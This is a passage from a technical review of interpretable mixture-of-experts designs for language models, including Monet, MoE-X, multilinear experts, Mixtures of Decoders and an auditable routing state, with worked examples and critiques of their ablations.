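To use this shortcut efficiently, Monet computes all 8,192 neurons for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero. Ordinary mixtures of experts skip idle experts, often by spreading them over many processors and sending each token to the right ones. Park and colleagues consider that impractical with 262,144 experts. In Monet, idle neurons therefore take as much computation as active ones, so Elhage and colleagues' reason for expecting less superposition in mixtures of experts doesn't apply.

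The reordered sum also reveals a bottleneck. The expression in brackets is a list of only 16 numbers, however many experts a head has selected. If a head gives weight to several bottom halves, their activations are averaged position by position before they reach any output weights. On each token, a head therefore behaves like a single expert with 16 neurons, whose activations and output weights are blended from those of the stored halves. Eight heads pass on 128 numbers in total, compared with 8,192 in an ordinary layer. Each pair still has a well-defined contribution, because everything after the activation function is linear, but the layer never computes that contribution separately.

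### The vertical cut

Vertical decomposition divides both the neurons and the output. A left half *i* has eight neurons, with input patterns *U*¹*_i*, and the weights that write the first 1,024 numbers of the expert's output. A right half *j* has eight other neurons and the weights that write the last 1,024 numbers. Without the constants, the pair computes

$$E_{ij}(x)=\begin{bmatrix}V^{11}_i & V^{12}_i\\ V^{21}_j & V^{22}_j\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\sigma(U^1_i x)\\ \sigma(U^2_j x)\end{bmatrix}$$

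All 16 neurons contribute to both parts of the output. The storage and total computation are the same as for the horizontal version.

Multiplying this out shows that half of the output weights have nothing to do with pairing. The first part of the output is

$$V^{11}_i\,\sigma(U^1_i x)+V^{12}_i\,\sigma(U^2_j x)$$

and only the second term involves the right half *j*. When the layer adds up all pairs, the weights *g*² in front of the first term sum to 1 and vanish. What remains is an ordinary mixture of 512 experts with eight neurons each, in which every selected left half adds its own output. The same happens on the right side. The other two terms mix left and right halves and go through the same kind of averaging as in the horizontal version. Park and colleagues found that the vertical version does somewhat better on benchmarks, and the terms that escape the averaging may be one reason.

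### A threshold in place of sorting

Picking the 32 highest of 512 scores requires sorting, which is slow on the chips used for training. Monet estimates instead where the cut-off should lie. It applies batch normalisation, which rescales each head's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across a whole batch of tokens. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 32 of 512 lie more than 1.53 standard deviations above the average, so the router keeps whatever exceeds 1.53. If no score does, it keeps the highest one. Park and colleagues took the idea from BatchTopK, a sparse autoencoder that likewise sets its cut-off for a batch and not for each token. After training, the model uses the averages it gathered during training. (The published code has 32 as its default.)

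The number of selected half-experts can therefore vary from token to token. Park and colleagues give an example with the phrase "City and County of San Francisco" in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. For the first group of layers, they add up each expert's routing scores over the eight heads and count the experts whose total exceeds 0.01. They find 11 such experts for "of", 16 for "and" and 102 for "County". Even 102 is a tiny fraction of 262,144, but it is many more than the handful of experts that an ordinary mixture of experts would run.

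### One router for four layers

Monet's routers are large, because each needs a vector for every half-expert in every head. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model that makes 8 × 1,024 vectors of 2,048 numbers, or 16.8 million weights, half as many as the experts of one layer have. Park and colleagues therefore compute routing scores in every fourth layer and reuse them in the next three. With 24 layers, the model needs six routers, and its size drops from 1.767 to 1.465 billion parameters. (In the published formulas, each set of scores depends on only half of the token vector. The saving of 302 million parameters fits routers that read all of it.)

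Park and colleagues label experts by group and number. The expert they call "Chemical Compounds" is number 147,040 in group 5 of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Group 5 covers layers 17 to 20, and a high routing score for this expert switches on four separate small networks, one in each layer, that share no weights. The label describes the text that gives the expert a high routing score, not what any of the four networks adds to the token. The model computes the scores from the token vector in layer 17, before the vector reaches the other three layers.

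### How separate the experts are

Each expert shares its bottom half with 511 other experts and its top half with a different 511, so it has no weights of its own. Each expert uses 65,536 weights, but because of this sharing the layer stores an average of only 128 per expert.

The number of experts depends on how finely the layer is divided. The same 8,192 neurons could form 1,024 half-experts of eight neurons, which would make about a million pairs, or 8,192 half-experts of one neuron, which would make 67 million. The input and output matrices would stay the same size, and only the constants and the routers would grow. The figure of 262,144 therefore counts the combinations the router can score and is a poor guide to how much the layer can store. Jermyn and colleagues found that extra neurons gave features room to separate, but Monet has no more neurons than an ordinary dense layer, which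 weakens one argument for expecting readable units from it. If its experts do separate concepts better, the more likely causes are that few half-experts are active at once and that the layer can recombine them.

The routing scores are tied together too. A head could give all 262,144 experts different scores, but it derives them from only 512 row weights and 512 column weights. Park and colleagues number each expert as 512 times its row plus its column, counting from zero. If their published labels follow this numbering, the "Chemical Compounds" expert is in row 287 and column 96. In group 4 of the same model, the expert for "Bay" in place names such as the Bay Area would be in row 95 and column 296, and the one for "Bay" in Bayesian statistics would be in row 105 and column 376. Suppose a head splits its weight equally between these two rows and between these two columns. Each of the two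 experts then gets a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but so do expert 49,016 (row 95, column 376) and expert 54,056 (row 105, column 296), whatever they represent.

PEER has a milder form of this problem. Any two experts in different rows and columns of its grid are opposite corners of a rectangle, and their scores add up to the same total as the scores of the experts at the other two corners. At least one of those other experts must therefore score at least as high as the weaker of the first two. This means a single head with *k* = 2 cannot pick two experts at opposite corners, except in a tie. But PEER can pick three corners without the fourth, and its experts share no weights.

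Additional heads loosen the constraint. If each of Monet's eight heads puts all its weight on one row and one column, the layer can select any eight experts without activating others. The trained model comes closer to this when each head's weight is more concentrated, which one of Monet's auxiliary losses encourages. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a head gives its strongest half-expert about half of the weight on average. If rows and columns vary independently, the strongest pair holds only about a quarter of the head's total weight, and the rest goes to other combinations.

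### Monet as a reshuffled feed-forward layer

All this suggests a plainer description of the horizontal version. Put bottom half 1 next to top half 1, bottom half 2 next to top half 2, and so on. The result is an ordinary feed-forward layer whose 8,192 neurons come in 512 blocks. Writing *a_i* for the activations of block *i* and leaving out the constants, the two layers compute

$$\text{ordinary: }\ \sum_i V_i\,a_i\qquad\qquad \text{Monet: }\ \sum_j V_j\sum_i G_{ij}\,a_i,\qquad G_{ij}=\sum_h g^1_{hi}\,g^2_{hj}$$

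where *h* runs over the heads. In the ordinary layer, the activations of each block go to that block's own output weights. In Monet, the table *G* decides how much of block *i* goes to the output weights of block *j*. Most of its entries are zero, and it changes with every token. If the router picks row 1 and column 3, the layer silences every block except block 1 and sends that block's activations out through the output weights of block 3.

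Monet is thus a feed-forward layer of the usual size with two changes. It forces most of the hidden layer to zero, and it reshuffles the rest. The sparsity is plausibly the main reason that concepts separate, as in a sparse autoencoder. The reshuffling restores some of the flexibility lost to sparsity, since one set of input patterns can lead to 512 different sets of output vectors. This flexibility is still limited, because with eight heads *G* is a sum of eight products of a column and a row, which rules out most tables, including the one that would reproduce the ordinary layer.

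The published results don't show how much the reshuffling contributes to interpretability. Park and colleagues' ablations, which change one part of the design at a time, cover the auxiliary losses and the sharing of routers but not the pairing. One could test the pairing by training a model with 512 ordinary experts of 16 neurons per layer, which would have the same number of neurons and the same sparsity but no pairs.

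It is also unclear whether single concepts belong to the pairs or to their halves. A pair gets a high routing score only if both of its halves do, so it can stand for a narrower concept than either half. For example, row 287 might respond to letters in any kind of formula and column 96 to scientific text. Together they would pick out chemical compounds, even though neither half is specific to chemistry. In that case, the 1,024 half-experts would represent broad categories, and the pairs would represent their intersections. The examples in Park and colleagues' main figure all describe pairs, so they don't show whether the halves are interpretable on their own.

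This difference matters when intervening in the model. Raising the weights of row 287 and column 96 to strengthen "Chemical Compounds" also strengthens other experts in that row and column. The reordered sum can't remove only this expert as it stands, because it never handles pairs one by one. To do so, the layer first has to write out the full table of 262,144 scores for each token, instead of 1,024 weights per head, and then set that expert's score to zero.

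## How does MoE-X make its experts sparse?

MoE-X keeps a small number of large experts, each with its own weights, and tries to reduce the number of neurons that fire inside them. Yang and colleagues find that in a standard layer, nearly every neuron in a selected expert stays active and the router is trained only for prediction. To correct both faults, MoE-X uses ReLU inside its experts and replaces the learned router with a formula that picks the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

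### Zeros inside the experts

In the main chess model, the two experts selected for each token have 4,096 neurons in total. With GELU, an average of about 4,091 of them were active. The average fell to about 313 with ReLU and an ordinary router, and to about 166, or 4%, with ReLU and the new router.

The drop from 4,091 to 313 overstates the gain in sparsity because the count treats every nonzero output as active. GELU turns an input of −3 into −0.004, which has almost no effect but counts as much as a strong activation. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the GELU neurons had outputs large enough to matter. The drop from 313 to 166 doesn't have this problem because it compares two ReLU models.

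ReLU can set activations to exactly zero, but it does not determine how many are zero. If an expert's weights were random and centred on zero, about half of its neurons would fire on any token, so the much lower figures result from training. A more direct method would be to penalise the total strength of the activations, as sparse autoencoders do. Yang and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, but it hardly reduced the number of active neurons and was hard to tune.

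### Predicting how many neurons will fire

To find the sparsest experts, the router uses summary statistics of each expert's weights to estimate how many of its neurons would be active. Running every expert and counting the active neurons would be simpler, but it would lose much of the computation that a mixture of experts saves.

Neuron *m* in an expert multiplies each number *x_i* in the token vector by a weight *u_mi* and adds up the products. The sum *h_m* is its pre-activation, and the neuron fires if this is above zero. For each position *i*, the router takes the weights that the expert's *D* neurons give to *x_i*, and computes their mean *μ_i* and variance *τ_i²*. Yang and colleagues assume that these weights follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. If the weights for different positions are also independent, the pre-activations follow a bell curve too, because means and variances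 add up:

$$h_m\sim\mathcal N(\mu_h,\tau_h^2),\qquad \mu_h=\sum_i\mu_i x_i,\qquad \tau_h^2=\sum_i\tau_i^2x_i^2$$

The chance that a neuron fires then depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. If Φ(*r*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *r*, the expected number of active neurons is

$$D\,\Phi(r),\qquad r=\frac{\mu_h}{\tau_h}$$

A ratio of 0 predicts that half of an expert's neurons will fire. In an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1.0 predicts that 15.9% will fire, or 325 neurons, and a ratio of −1.7 predicts 4.5%, or 91 neurons.

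The estimated mean, *μ_h*, is exactly the average pre-activation of the expert's neurons, whatever the weights are. The estimated variance is only right if the weights for different positions are unrelated. For example, an expert might have four neurons with weights (−1, 0), (0, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, −2). On the token (1, 1), each neuron has a pre-activation of −1, so none fires. The weights for each position have a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1.25, so the router correctly calculates a mean pre-activation of −1 but estimates the variance as 2.5 when it is really zero, and therefore predicts about one active neuron.

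Weights in trained networks are unlikely to be independent, because a neuron learns to detect an input pattern through a particular combination of weights. But the router only has to rank the experts correctly. Yang and colleagues compared its scores with the number of active neurons over 5,000 sentences and found a correlation stronger than −0.95, so experts with high scores had few active neurons. An ordinary router's scores were often inaccurate measures of sparsity.

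### From predicted counts to routing scores

The router gives expert *j* the raw score

$$s_j=-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{r_j}{\sqrt2}\right)=1-2\,\Phi(r_j)$$

The error function, erf, is a rescaled version of Φ, so the score is 1 minus twice the predicted share of active neurons. (The relation between the two functions is exact, although the paper calls it an approximation.) As in an ordinary mixture of experts, the router keeps the *k* highest scores and applies a softmax to them.

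Suppose the two selected experts have the ratios used above. The one with 325 expected active neurons has a raw score of 0.68, and the one with 91 has 0.91. The exponentials of these scores are 1.98 and 2.49, which give routing scores of 0.44 and 0.56. The second expert is expected to have less than a third as many active neurons as the first, but it gets only slightly more weight.

The weights stay close together because the raw scores can't go below −1 or above 1. An ordinary router has no such limits, so it can give nearly all the weight to one expert. In MoE-X the most uneven split possible between two experts is 0.88 to 0.12, which occurs when one has no active neurons and the other has all of them active. In the trained chess model, the selected experts have about 4% of their neurons active on average. Even if one had none active and the other 8%, their weights would be 0.54 and 0.46.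 The weighting therefore has very little effect on the output, and the router influences it mainly by selecting experts.

The estimate takes little computation. Computing every pre-activation in the chess model takes 8 × 2,048 × 512 = 8.4 million multiplications per token. The router needs one product for the mean and one for the variance of each expert, or 2 × 8 × 512 = 8,192 multiplications, twice as many as an ordinary router. It also calculates the means and variances of the weights, but these are the same for every token in a batch. With about 100,000 characters in a training batch, the total is roughly a thousandth of the computation needed for a full count. After training, the weights no longer change, so the model can store these statistics.

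The implementation formula in the preprint seems to lack a square root. It divides the mean by the summed variances, *τ_h²*, while the derivation divides by the standard deviation, *τ_h*. This can change which expert the router chooses. Suppose the pre-activations in expert A have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and those in expert B have a mean of −3.4 and a standard deviation of 2. The correct ratios are −1.0 for A and −1.7 for B, so the router should choose B. Dividing by the variance gives −2.0 for A and −0.85 for B, so the router would choose A. The printed formula also depends on the length of the token vector. Doubling every number in the vector halves the ratio, although the same neurons fire.

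The error may be only in the printed formula and not in the code. The strong correlation with actual counts suggests that the router in the experiments worked, although both formulas would rank the experts identically if the experts all had about the same variance. A released model could settle this, but as of August 2026 Yang and colleagues had not linked one to the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models.

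### How the router changes the experts

Training can adjust an ordinary router's weights without changing the experts, but the MoE-X router has no weights of its own. It computes its scores from the experts' input weights, and Yang and colleagues let gradients pass through the scores to those weights. If the model would predict a token better by relying more on an expert, training makes that expert's neurons less likely to fire on the token. They argue that this encourages sparser activations.

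The routing scores of the selected experts must add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. With two selected experts, the training signal pushes their raw scores in opposite directions by equal amounts, making the more useful expert sparser on that token and the less useful one denser. This ties sparsity to usefulness but does not by itself reduce the total number of active neurons.

Load balancing also works differently in MoE-X. It uses the usual loss term, with a small weight of 0.001. In an ordinary layer this term can adjust the router alone, but in MoE-X it can steer tokens away from an overused expert only by making more of that expert's neurons fire or fewer fire in the others.

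Yang and colleagues cite the drop from 313 to 166 active neurons as evidence that the router enforces sparsity. Part of that drop must come from selection, because choosing the two sparsest experts out of eight lowers the count even if the experts stay the same. Applying the new router to an already trained model with ReLU experts would show how much selection contributes, and the rest of the drop would come from training.

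### What each change contributes

The ablations test the two changes separately and together, using two chess scores. Coverage uses the best single neuron for each property, and reconstruction combines many precise neurons.

| Activation function | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | sparsity-aware | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |
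| ReLU | sparsity-aware | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU accounts for almost all of the improvement in reconstruction, raising the score by 0.095. Adding the router raises it by another 0.011, even though the router nearly halves the number of active neurons. Without ReLU, the router lowers coverage by 0.020.

Coverage hardly changes. The complete design scores 0.004 above the version with neither change, and each change on its own scores lower. Yang and colleagues give one result per combination and don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so differences of about 0.01 could be due to chance. Coverage is closer than reconstruction to the aim of one neuron per concept, so the ablations offer little evidence that MoE-X's changes achieve that aim. They do suggest that its neurons produce fewer false positives. A neuron that stays at exactly zero on the wrong positions has high precision even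 if it misses many of the right ones, and high precision helps reconstruction more than coverage.

ReLU also seems to help only inside a mixture of experts. In the dense chess model, replacing GELU with ReLU lowered the reconstruction score from 0.608 to 0.581 and also reduced coverage. Yang and colleagues don't explain this difference.

### Starting from a dense model

The score of 0.840 also depends on how MoE-X is initialised. Yang and colleagues start from the weights of a trained dense model, a practice known as upcycling. They had found that coverage in a dense chess model kept rising after its prediction loss levelled off, so readable neurons may need long training. Each expert in a mixture gets less training because it learns only from the tokens it receives, which is a quarter of them on average when two of eight experts are active.

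Upcycling made a larger difference than either architectural change. MoE-X scored 0.657 on reconstruction and 0.398 on coverage when trained from scratch, compared with 0.840 and 0.428 when upcycled. Some of that gain may reflect additional training, since the dense weights had already been through a full training run. As a control, Yang and colleagues trained the dense model further, for the same number of steps, and its reconstruction score rose from 0.608 to 0.674. That is still far below the upcycled MoE-X, though slightly above the version trained from scratch. There is no result for a MoE-X trained from scratch for longer, so it is unclear whether the dense starting weights matter or only the training time.

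This makes the ablations harder to interpret. The model with neither change has the same scores as the Switch Transformer in the paper's main comparison. Yang and colleagues say they upcycled MoE-X, but not whether they upcycled that model. If they trained it from scratch, some of the improvement credited to ReLU may come from upcycling. MoE-X trained from scratch would then also be worse than the Switch Transformer on both scores.

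Upcycling a dense model normally means copying its feed-forward layer into every expert. An ordinary router starts with random weights, so it sends different tokens to different copies and they begin to diverge. The MoE-X router would instead give eight identical experts the same score on every token. Something has to make the experts differ first, such as random noise in the copies or the load-balancing term, but the paper doesn't describe this step.

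The copies may also help explain why upcycling improved reconstruction much more than coverage. MoE-X starts with eight copies of every neuron in the dense model, and each copy can fire only on tokens that reach its expert. Together, eight copies of a knight detector may find most knights, which raises reconstruction. But even the best single copy misses knights on tokens routed to other experts, which limits coverage.

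### Is the sparsest expert the most relevant one?

In a summary for lay readers, Yang and colleagues compare MoE-X to a team of consultants where each question goes to the one or two most relevant. They then say the router chooses experts that are very selective in what they respond to. Relevance and selectivity are different properties. An expert may have few active neurons because a handful of them match the token closely, or because the token has nothing to do with the expert.

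For example, three small experts might have activations of (6, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0) on the same token. The first looks more relevant than the second because it has one neuron that matches strongly rather than four that match weakly. A router that minimises the number of active neurons would also rank the first above the second, but it would rank the third highest, even though that expert returns nothing.

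The formula does not prevent this, because the mean *μ_h* is the dot product of the token with the average input pattern of the expert's neurons. The MoE-X router scores experts higher when their average pattern points away from the token, whereas an ordinary router scores them higher when their learned vectors match it.

Other researchers have taken the opposite approach and selected experts with large activations. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, remove the router, let every expert compute some of its internal activations, and continue only with the experts in which these are largest. They split the weight matrices into smaller factors to limit the extra computation. They trained language models of 700 million to 4 billion parameters this way and report better results than with traditional mixtures of experts at similar efficiency. *Coupling Experts and Routers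 in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) gives the rationale that the size of the activations reflects how well an expert's abilities match the input. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives each expert its own threshold, so that an expert with weak activations stays inactive. Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *ERMoE*, instead measure the match by the angle between a token and a set of directions belonging to each expert, and report that their experts became more interpretable in image models.

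By MoE-X's own assumptions, a sparse expert also tends to be a weak one. Take the experts with ratios of −1.0 and −1.7 again, and suppose their pre-activations have the same standard deviation. After ReLU, the vector of activations in the first expert has an expected length of about 12.4 standard deviations, compared with 5.3 in the second. A router that looked for strong activations at this point would choose the first expert, while MoE-X prefers the second. (Lv and colleagues measure activations at an earlier stage inside the expert, so their ranking need not be the exact reverse.)

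Training could still make sparsity a sign of relevance. The router has no weights of its own, so an expert's score for a token can rise only if the expert becomes sparser on that token, and training on the prediction loss makes it sparser when it is useful. Experts also adapt to the tokens they receive, so an expert that was a poor match at first can become a good one. The chess results are consistent with this, since choosing sparse experts did not visibly worsen prediction. MoE-X had a prediction loss of 0.211, compared with 0.212 for the Switch Transformer.

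Even so, an expert can be useful without having a recognisable subject. The neurons that Yang and colleagues list for expert 2 of their small language model respond to times of day, hyphenated words and repeated punctuation marks. Those listed for expert 6 include neurons that respond to acronyms, brackets around numbers or letters, and contractions such as "can't". These are only a few of the thousands of neurons in each expert, but they suggest no common theme that would make either expert the relevant one for a token.

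In a two-dimensional map of the input patterns from the chess model, the patterns of four of the eight experts form clusters, which they don't in a Switch Transformer. Yang and colleagues link these clusters to interpretable topics, but the router may produce such clusters without any topics being involved. It distinguishes experts only by the averages and variances of their weights, so training may push the averages apart.

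The ablations can't show whether the router finds relevant experts, because they compare it only with an ordinary learned router and report no prediction loss for the separate combinations. A useful control would keep the ReLU experts and select among them at random or by how strongly they activate. If the chess scores stayed near 0.43 and 0.84, choosing the sparsest experts would have little effect on how readable their neurons are.

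## What other ways are there to build interpretable experts?

Monet builds each expert from two interchangeable halves and shares those halves among experts. In two other designs, the experts share a common layer, and each expert is little more than a list of adjustments to it. Other researchers have changed what the router records, or have used experts simple enough to read directly.

### Experts as settings of a shared layer

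Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, treat each expert as a single matrix *W_n* with no activation function inside it. The layer stores *R* input patterns *k_r* and *R* output vectors *v_r*, much like an ordinary feed-forward layer, and all experts use all of them. An expert's only weights of its own are *R* gains *c_nr*, which set how strongly it uses each pattern:

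$$W_n=\sum_{r=1}^{R}c_{nr}\,v_r k_r^{\top},\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N}g_nW_nx=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}g_n c_{nr}\Big)(k_r\cdot x)\,v_r$$

The second equation gives the layer's output, with *g_n* as the routing scores. The layer mixes the experts' gains first and then applies the shared patterns once, so it never has to build any expert's matrix.

For example, suppose a token matches two shared patterns with strengths 3 and 1, and the patterns' output vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Expert A has gains (2, 0) and a routing score of 0.75, and expert B has gains (0, 4) and a score of 0.25. Run separately, the experts would return (6, 0) and (0, 4), and weighting these by the routing scores gives (4.5, 1). Mixing the gains with the same scores first gives (1.5, 1), and multiplying these by the strengths also gives (4.5, 1).

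This is called a CP factorisation. It stores *R* × (*N* + *I* + *O*) numbers for *N* experts with *I* inputs and *O* outputs, compared with *N* × *I* × *O* for separate matrices. The researchers also tested a tensor-ring factorisation, a more complicated scheme that needs fewer parameters when there are many experts.

Instead of selecting a fixed number of experts, the router uses entmax, a relative of softmax that can give low-scoring experts a weight of exactly zero. All the experts take part in one calculation. This design avoids the abrupt cut-off of top-*k* selection, which gradients can't pass through. The researchers found they needed no load-balancing loss.

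### Testing experts on labelled images

The best evidence of specialisation comes from images. The researchers took two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINO, added a multilinear layer at or near the output, and trained them further on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 32 experts in the layer, one handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. With 256 experts, many handled only one class or one broader category.

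To measure this, they removed one expert at a time by setting its matrix to zero, and recorded the share of its accuracy that each class lost. If one class loses all its accuracy and the other 999 are unchanged, the expert scores 0, the best possible. Otherwise, the score is the distance between its list of losses and that ideal. The average score improved steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024.

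The score, however, mixes how many classes an expert serves with how strongly it affects them. An expert whose removal eliminates all accuracy on both limousines and quilts scores 1. One whose removal eliminates a tenth of the accuracy on limousines, and affects nothing else, scores 0.9, almost as bad, even though it serves only one class. In the plotted examples, having more experts went with losses that were both larger and confined to fewer classes, so some of the improvement may come from stronger experts rather than purer ones. The average also leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing.

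ImageNet is also a favourable case because the model is trained to distinguish a fixed list of classes, which a language model doesn't have. The researchers looked for experts that matched those classes, and the 1,024 experts were enough for one per class.

A second experiment used the routing scores to correct a bias. A model with 128 experts, trained to recognise attributes of faces, identified blond hair correctly in only 41% of blond men. The researchers averaged the routing scores over training images of blond men, then raised the model's "blond" output more for new images whose routing scores were closer to this average. Accuracy for blond men rose to 85%, while accuracy at judging blond hair over the whole test set fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. This shows that the routing scores together distinguish blond men from other people, but not that any single expert does, because the correction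 uses all the scores.

### The multilinear language model

For text, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch with 256 experts in every feed-forward block. Storing these experts separately would take 14.5 billion weights, but the factorised version needs only 57 million, about as many as the original feed-forward layers. The model's validation loss was 2.893 with the CP factorisation and 2.886 with the tensor ring, compared with 2.876 for the ordinary model.

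The evidence that these experts specialise is much weaker. In layer 5, one expert was most active on compound adjectives and another on equality and comparison signs, but the researchers chose these examples by hand. When they instead listed the first twelve experts, they found clear themes but also some unrelated text. In a larger model with 2,048 experts per layer, they could steer the output towards topics such as the weather or police violence by adding a vector associated with one expert to the model's activations, but they report that many other experts had no such recognisable effect. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* acknowledges that its evidence for specialisation in large models is only qualitative.

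One expert's contribution is also harder to isolate in these models. A feed-forward block has two multilinear layers with a GELU between them, and the first layer blends its experts before the GELU. Because GELU is not linear, its output can't be split into one part per expert. Monet avoids this by blending after the activation function.

The factorisation also limits the experts. A matrix built from *R* patterns has a rank of at most *R*, so its outputs vary in at most *R* independent directions. The parameter count implies that *R* is at most about 580 in the GPT-2 model, whereas an ordinary weight matrix there can have a rank of 768. The researchers defend this restriction with a test on a trained image model, in which they discarded half the components of every feed-forward weight matrix with almost no loss of accuracy.

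### Mixture of Decoders

A later design removes the limit on rank. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) freeze a trained language model and train a new layer to imitate one of its feed-forward layers. They call the new layer a Mixture of Decoders, after the decoder matrix, which turns the hidden neurons' activations into the layer's output.

All the experts share one set of hidden neurons, with activations *z*, and one decoder *D*. Expert *n* adds a list of gains *c_n*, one for each number in the output:

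$$\sum_n g_n\,\big(c_n * (D^{\top}z)\big)=\Big(\sum_n g_n c_n\Big)*\big(D^{\top}z\big)$$

The star means entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose the shared decoder returns (2, 3) and two experts are active. Their gains are (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 2), and their routing scores are 1 and 0.5. (The scores need not add up to 1 here.) The combined gains are (1.1, 1.5), so the layer returns (2.2, 4.5).

Expert *n* is the shared decoder *D* with each column multiplied by a number. Multiplying columns by nonzero numbers doesn't change a matrix's rank, so every expert has the same rank as *D*. The version for GPT-2 has 21,490 experts. Their matrices would contain about 51 billion weights if stored separately, but the whole layer, including its router, has 37.7 million.

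A full-rank expert still has limited freedom, because it has only 768 decoder weights of its own, not many more than the 580 or so in each matrix of a multilinear expert. It can stretch, shrink or flip the entries of the shared output, but it can't combine the hidden neurons in a new way. The extra rank ensures that no direction is lost from the output, but the experts remain similar to one another.

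The meaning of "expert" is also becoming very broad. Many recent language models use gated linear units, feed-forward layers that multiply two sets of activations entry by entry. Oldfield and colleagues prove that the first half of such a layer is already a mixture of experts, in which each expert's matrix has rank 1. However, it has no router to keep most of the experts inactive.

### Accuracy compared with transcoders

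The main alternatives are transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward layer with a much wider one and allow only *K* of its neurons to be active. If 32 neurons are active, the transcoder's output is a combination of 32 vectors, regardless of the output's dimension. A Mixture of Decoders with 32 active experts isn't limited in this way, because each expert can produce outputs in every direction.

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 substitute layers for four models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They gave transcoders and Mixtures of Decoders the same number of parameters, replaced the original layer with each substitute, and measured how well the model then predicted text. The Mixture of Decoders did better at every value of *K*, and its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. It also beat skip transcoders, which have an extra linear path from input to output and slightly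 more parameters. Its accuracy hardly depended on *K*, whereas transcoders usually lose some accuracy at sparse settings.

But *K* counts every active neuron in a transcoder and only the active experts in a Mixture of Decoders. At *K* = 32 in GPT-2, the transcoder's other 24,544 neurons are at zero, while the Mixture of Decoders can also have all 3,072 of its shared hidden neurons active. Much of its accuracy plausibly comes from this dense part, which is as hard to interpret as the original layer.

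An active transcoder neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, whereas an active expert adds a vector that depends on thousands of shared activations. A reader can therefore learn from the routing score when an expert acts, but much less about what it does. The dense part can also carry features that the sparse units don't show, as the normalisation step can in softmax linear units.

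Mixture of Decoders experts and transcoder neurons did about equally well in two tests of interpretability. Oldfield and colleagues searched for single experts or neurons whose routing score or activation predicts a known property of a text, such as whether a news article is about sport. The best experts did about as well as the best neurons over 34 such tasks. The researchers also amplified each of the first 100 units in turn while the model continued the words "Let's talk about". Two other language models rated whether the continuations shared a theme and remained fluent, and gave both designs similar ratings. The Mixture of Decoders is therefore more accurate and, as far as these tests measure it, about as interpretable.

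One of the active experts is usually not specialised. Without being instructed to, the layers learned a common expert that performs a basic transformation for all tokens, which leaves the others free to specialise. In initial tests, Oldfield and colleagues were able to train layers without this common expert, though performance dropped slightly.

Researchers fit a Mixture of Decoders to a model that has already been trained, so the design is not interpretable by construction. It can permanently replace the original layer, which makes its experts part of the model that people use, but any error in imitating that layer then changes the model's behaviour. One advantage of fitting it afterwards is that the imitation minimises squared error, so Bricken and colleagues' argument that next-token prediction rewards shared units doesn't apply to it directly. These experiments don't show whether the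 same experts would form if the layer were trained from the start to predict text.

### A record of routing decisions

*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, September 2026) proposes a design for tracing why a router chose one expert over another, when the reasons may have built up over many earlier layers. The paper cites both Monet and MoE-X but, unlike them, does not aim to give experts or neurons a meaning.

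Each token gets a second vector of 128 numbers, the routing state, which starts at zero. After each layer, a small learned function adds something to it, a step they call a write. Routers use this state along with the ordinary token vector, but experts don't have access to it. In layer *L*, the state *m_L* gives expert *a* the following lead over expert *b*:

$$(q_a-q_b)\cdot m_L=\sum_{\ell<L}(q_a-q_b)\cdot\Delta m_\ell$$

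Here *q_a* and *q_b* are the router's weights for the state, and *Δm_ℓ* is layer *ℓ*'s update. If three earlier layers contributed 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3, those contributions add up to exactly the lead of 0.8. Each layer has 16 experts plus one that is always active, all of them ordinary feed-forward networks with separate weights.

Javat and Kazakov tested the design on two small language models, SmolLM2 and Gemma, which they upcycled into mixtures of experts with about 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each version three times. On average, perplexity stayed within 0.2% of that of an ordinary mixture of experts. When they removed the state's contribution to a router, the pair of experts it selected changed in 87.6% of cases for SmolLM2 and 69.9% for Gemma, so the routers relied on the state. More than 90% of the state's contributions, by size, came from writes before the most recent one.

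They also tested whether keeping old writes matters, using a control that overwrites the state in every layer. A classifier could predict the top expert four or eight layers later more accurately from the accumulated state than from the control's, by 19.4 percentage points for SmolLM2 and 12.2 for Gemma. But the ordinary token vector also contains this information, and a classifier trained on a compressed version of it did slightly better than one trained on the state.

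The record is exact but leaves out the ordinary token vector's influence on the router. A large entry also doesn't guarantee a large effect. When Javat and Kazakov deleted writes and reran the rest of the model, the correlation between a write's entry and the effect of deleting it was 0.82 for Gemma but only 0.37 for SmolLM2. A score based on gradients predicted the effects better, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.77.

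An auditor could learn from this record that layer 5 favoured expert 3, but not what expert 3 does or why layer 5 favoured it. The record is not evidence that the experts specialise, and Javat and Kazakov don't claim that they do. They also discuss another 2026 design, Memory-Aware Routing by Hou and colleagues, which does aim at specialisation. It tracks each expert's routing preferences to keep them stable.

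### Experts that are simple models

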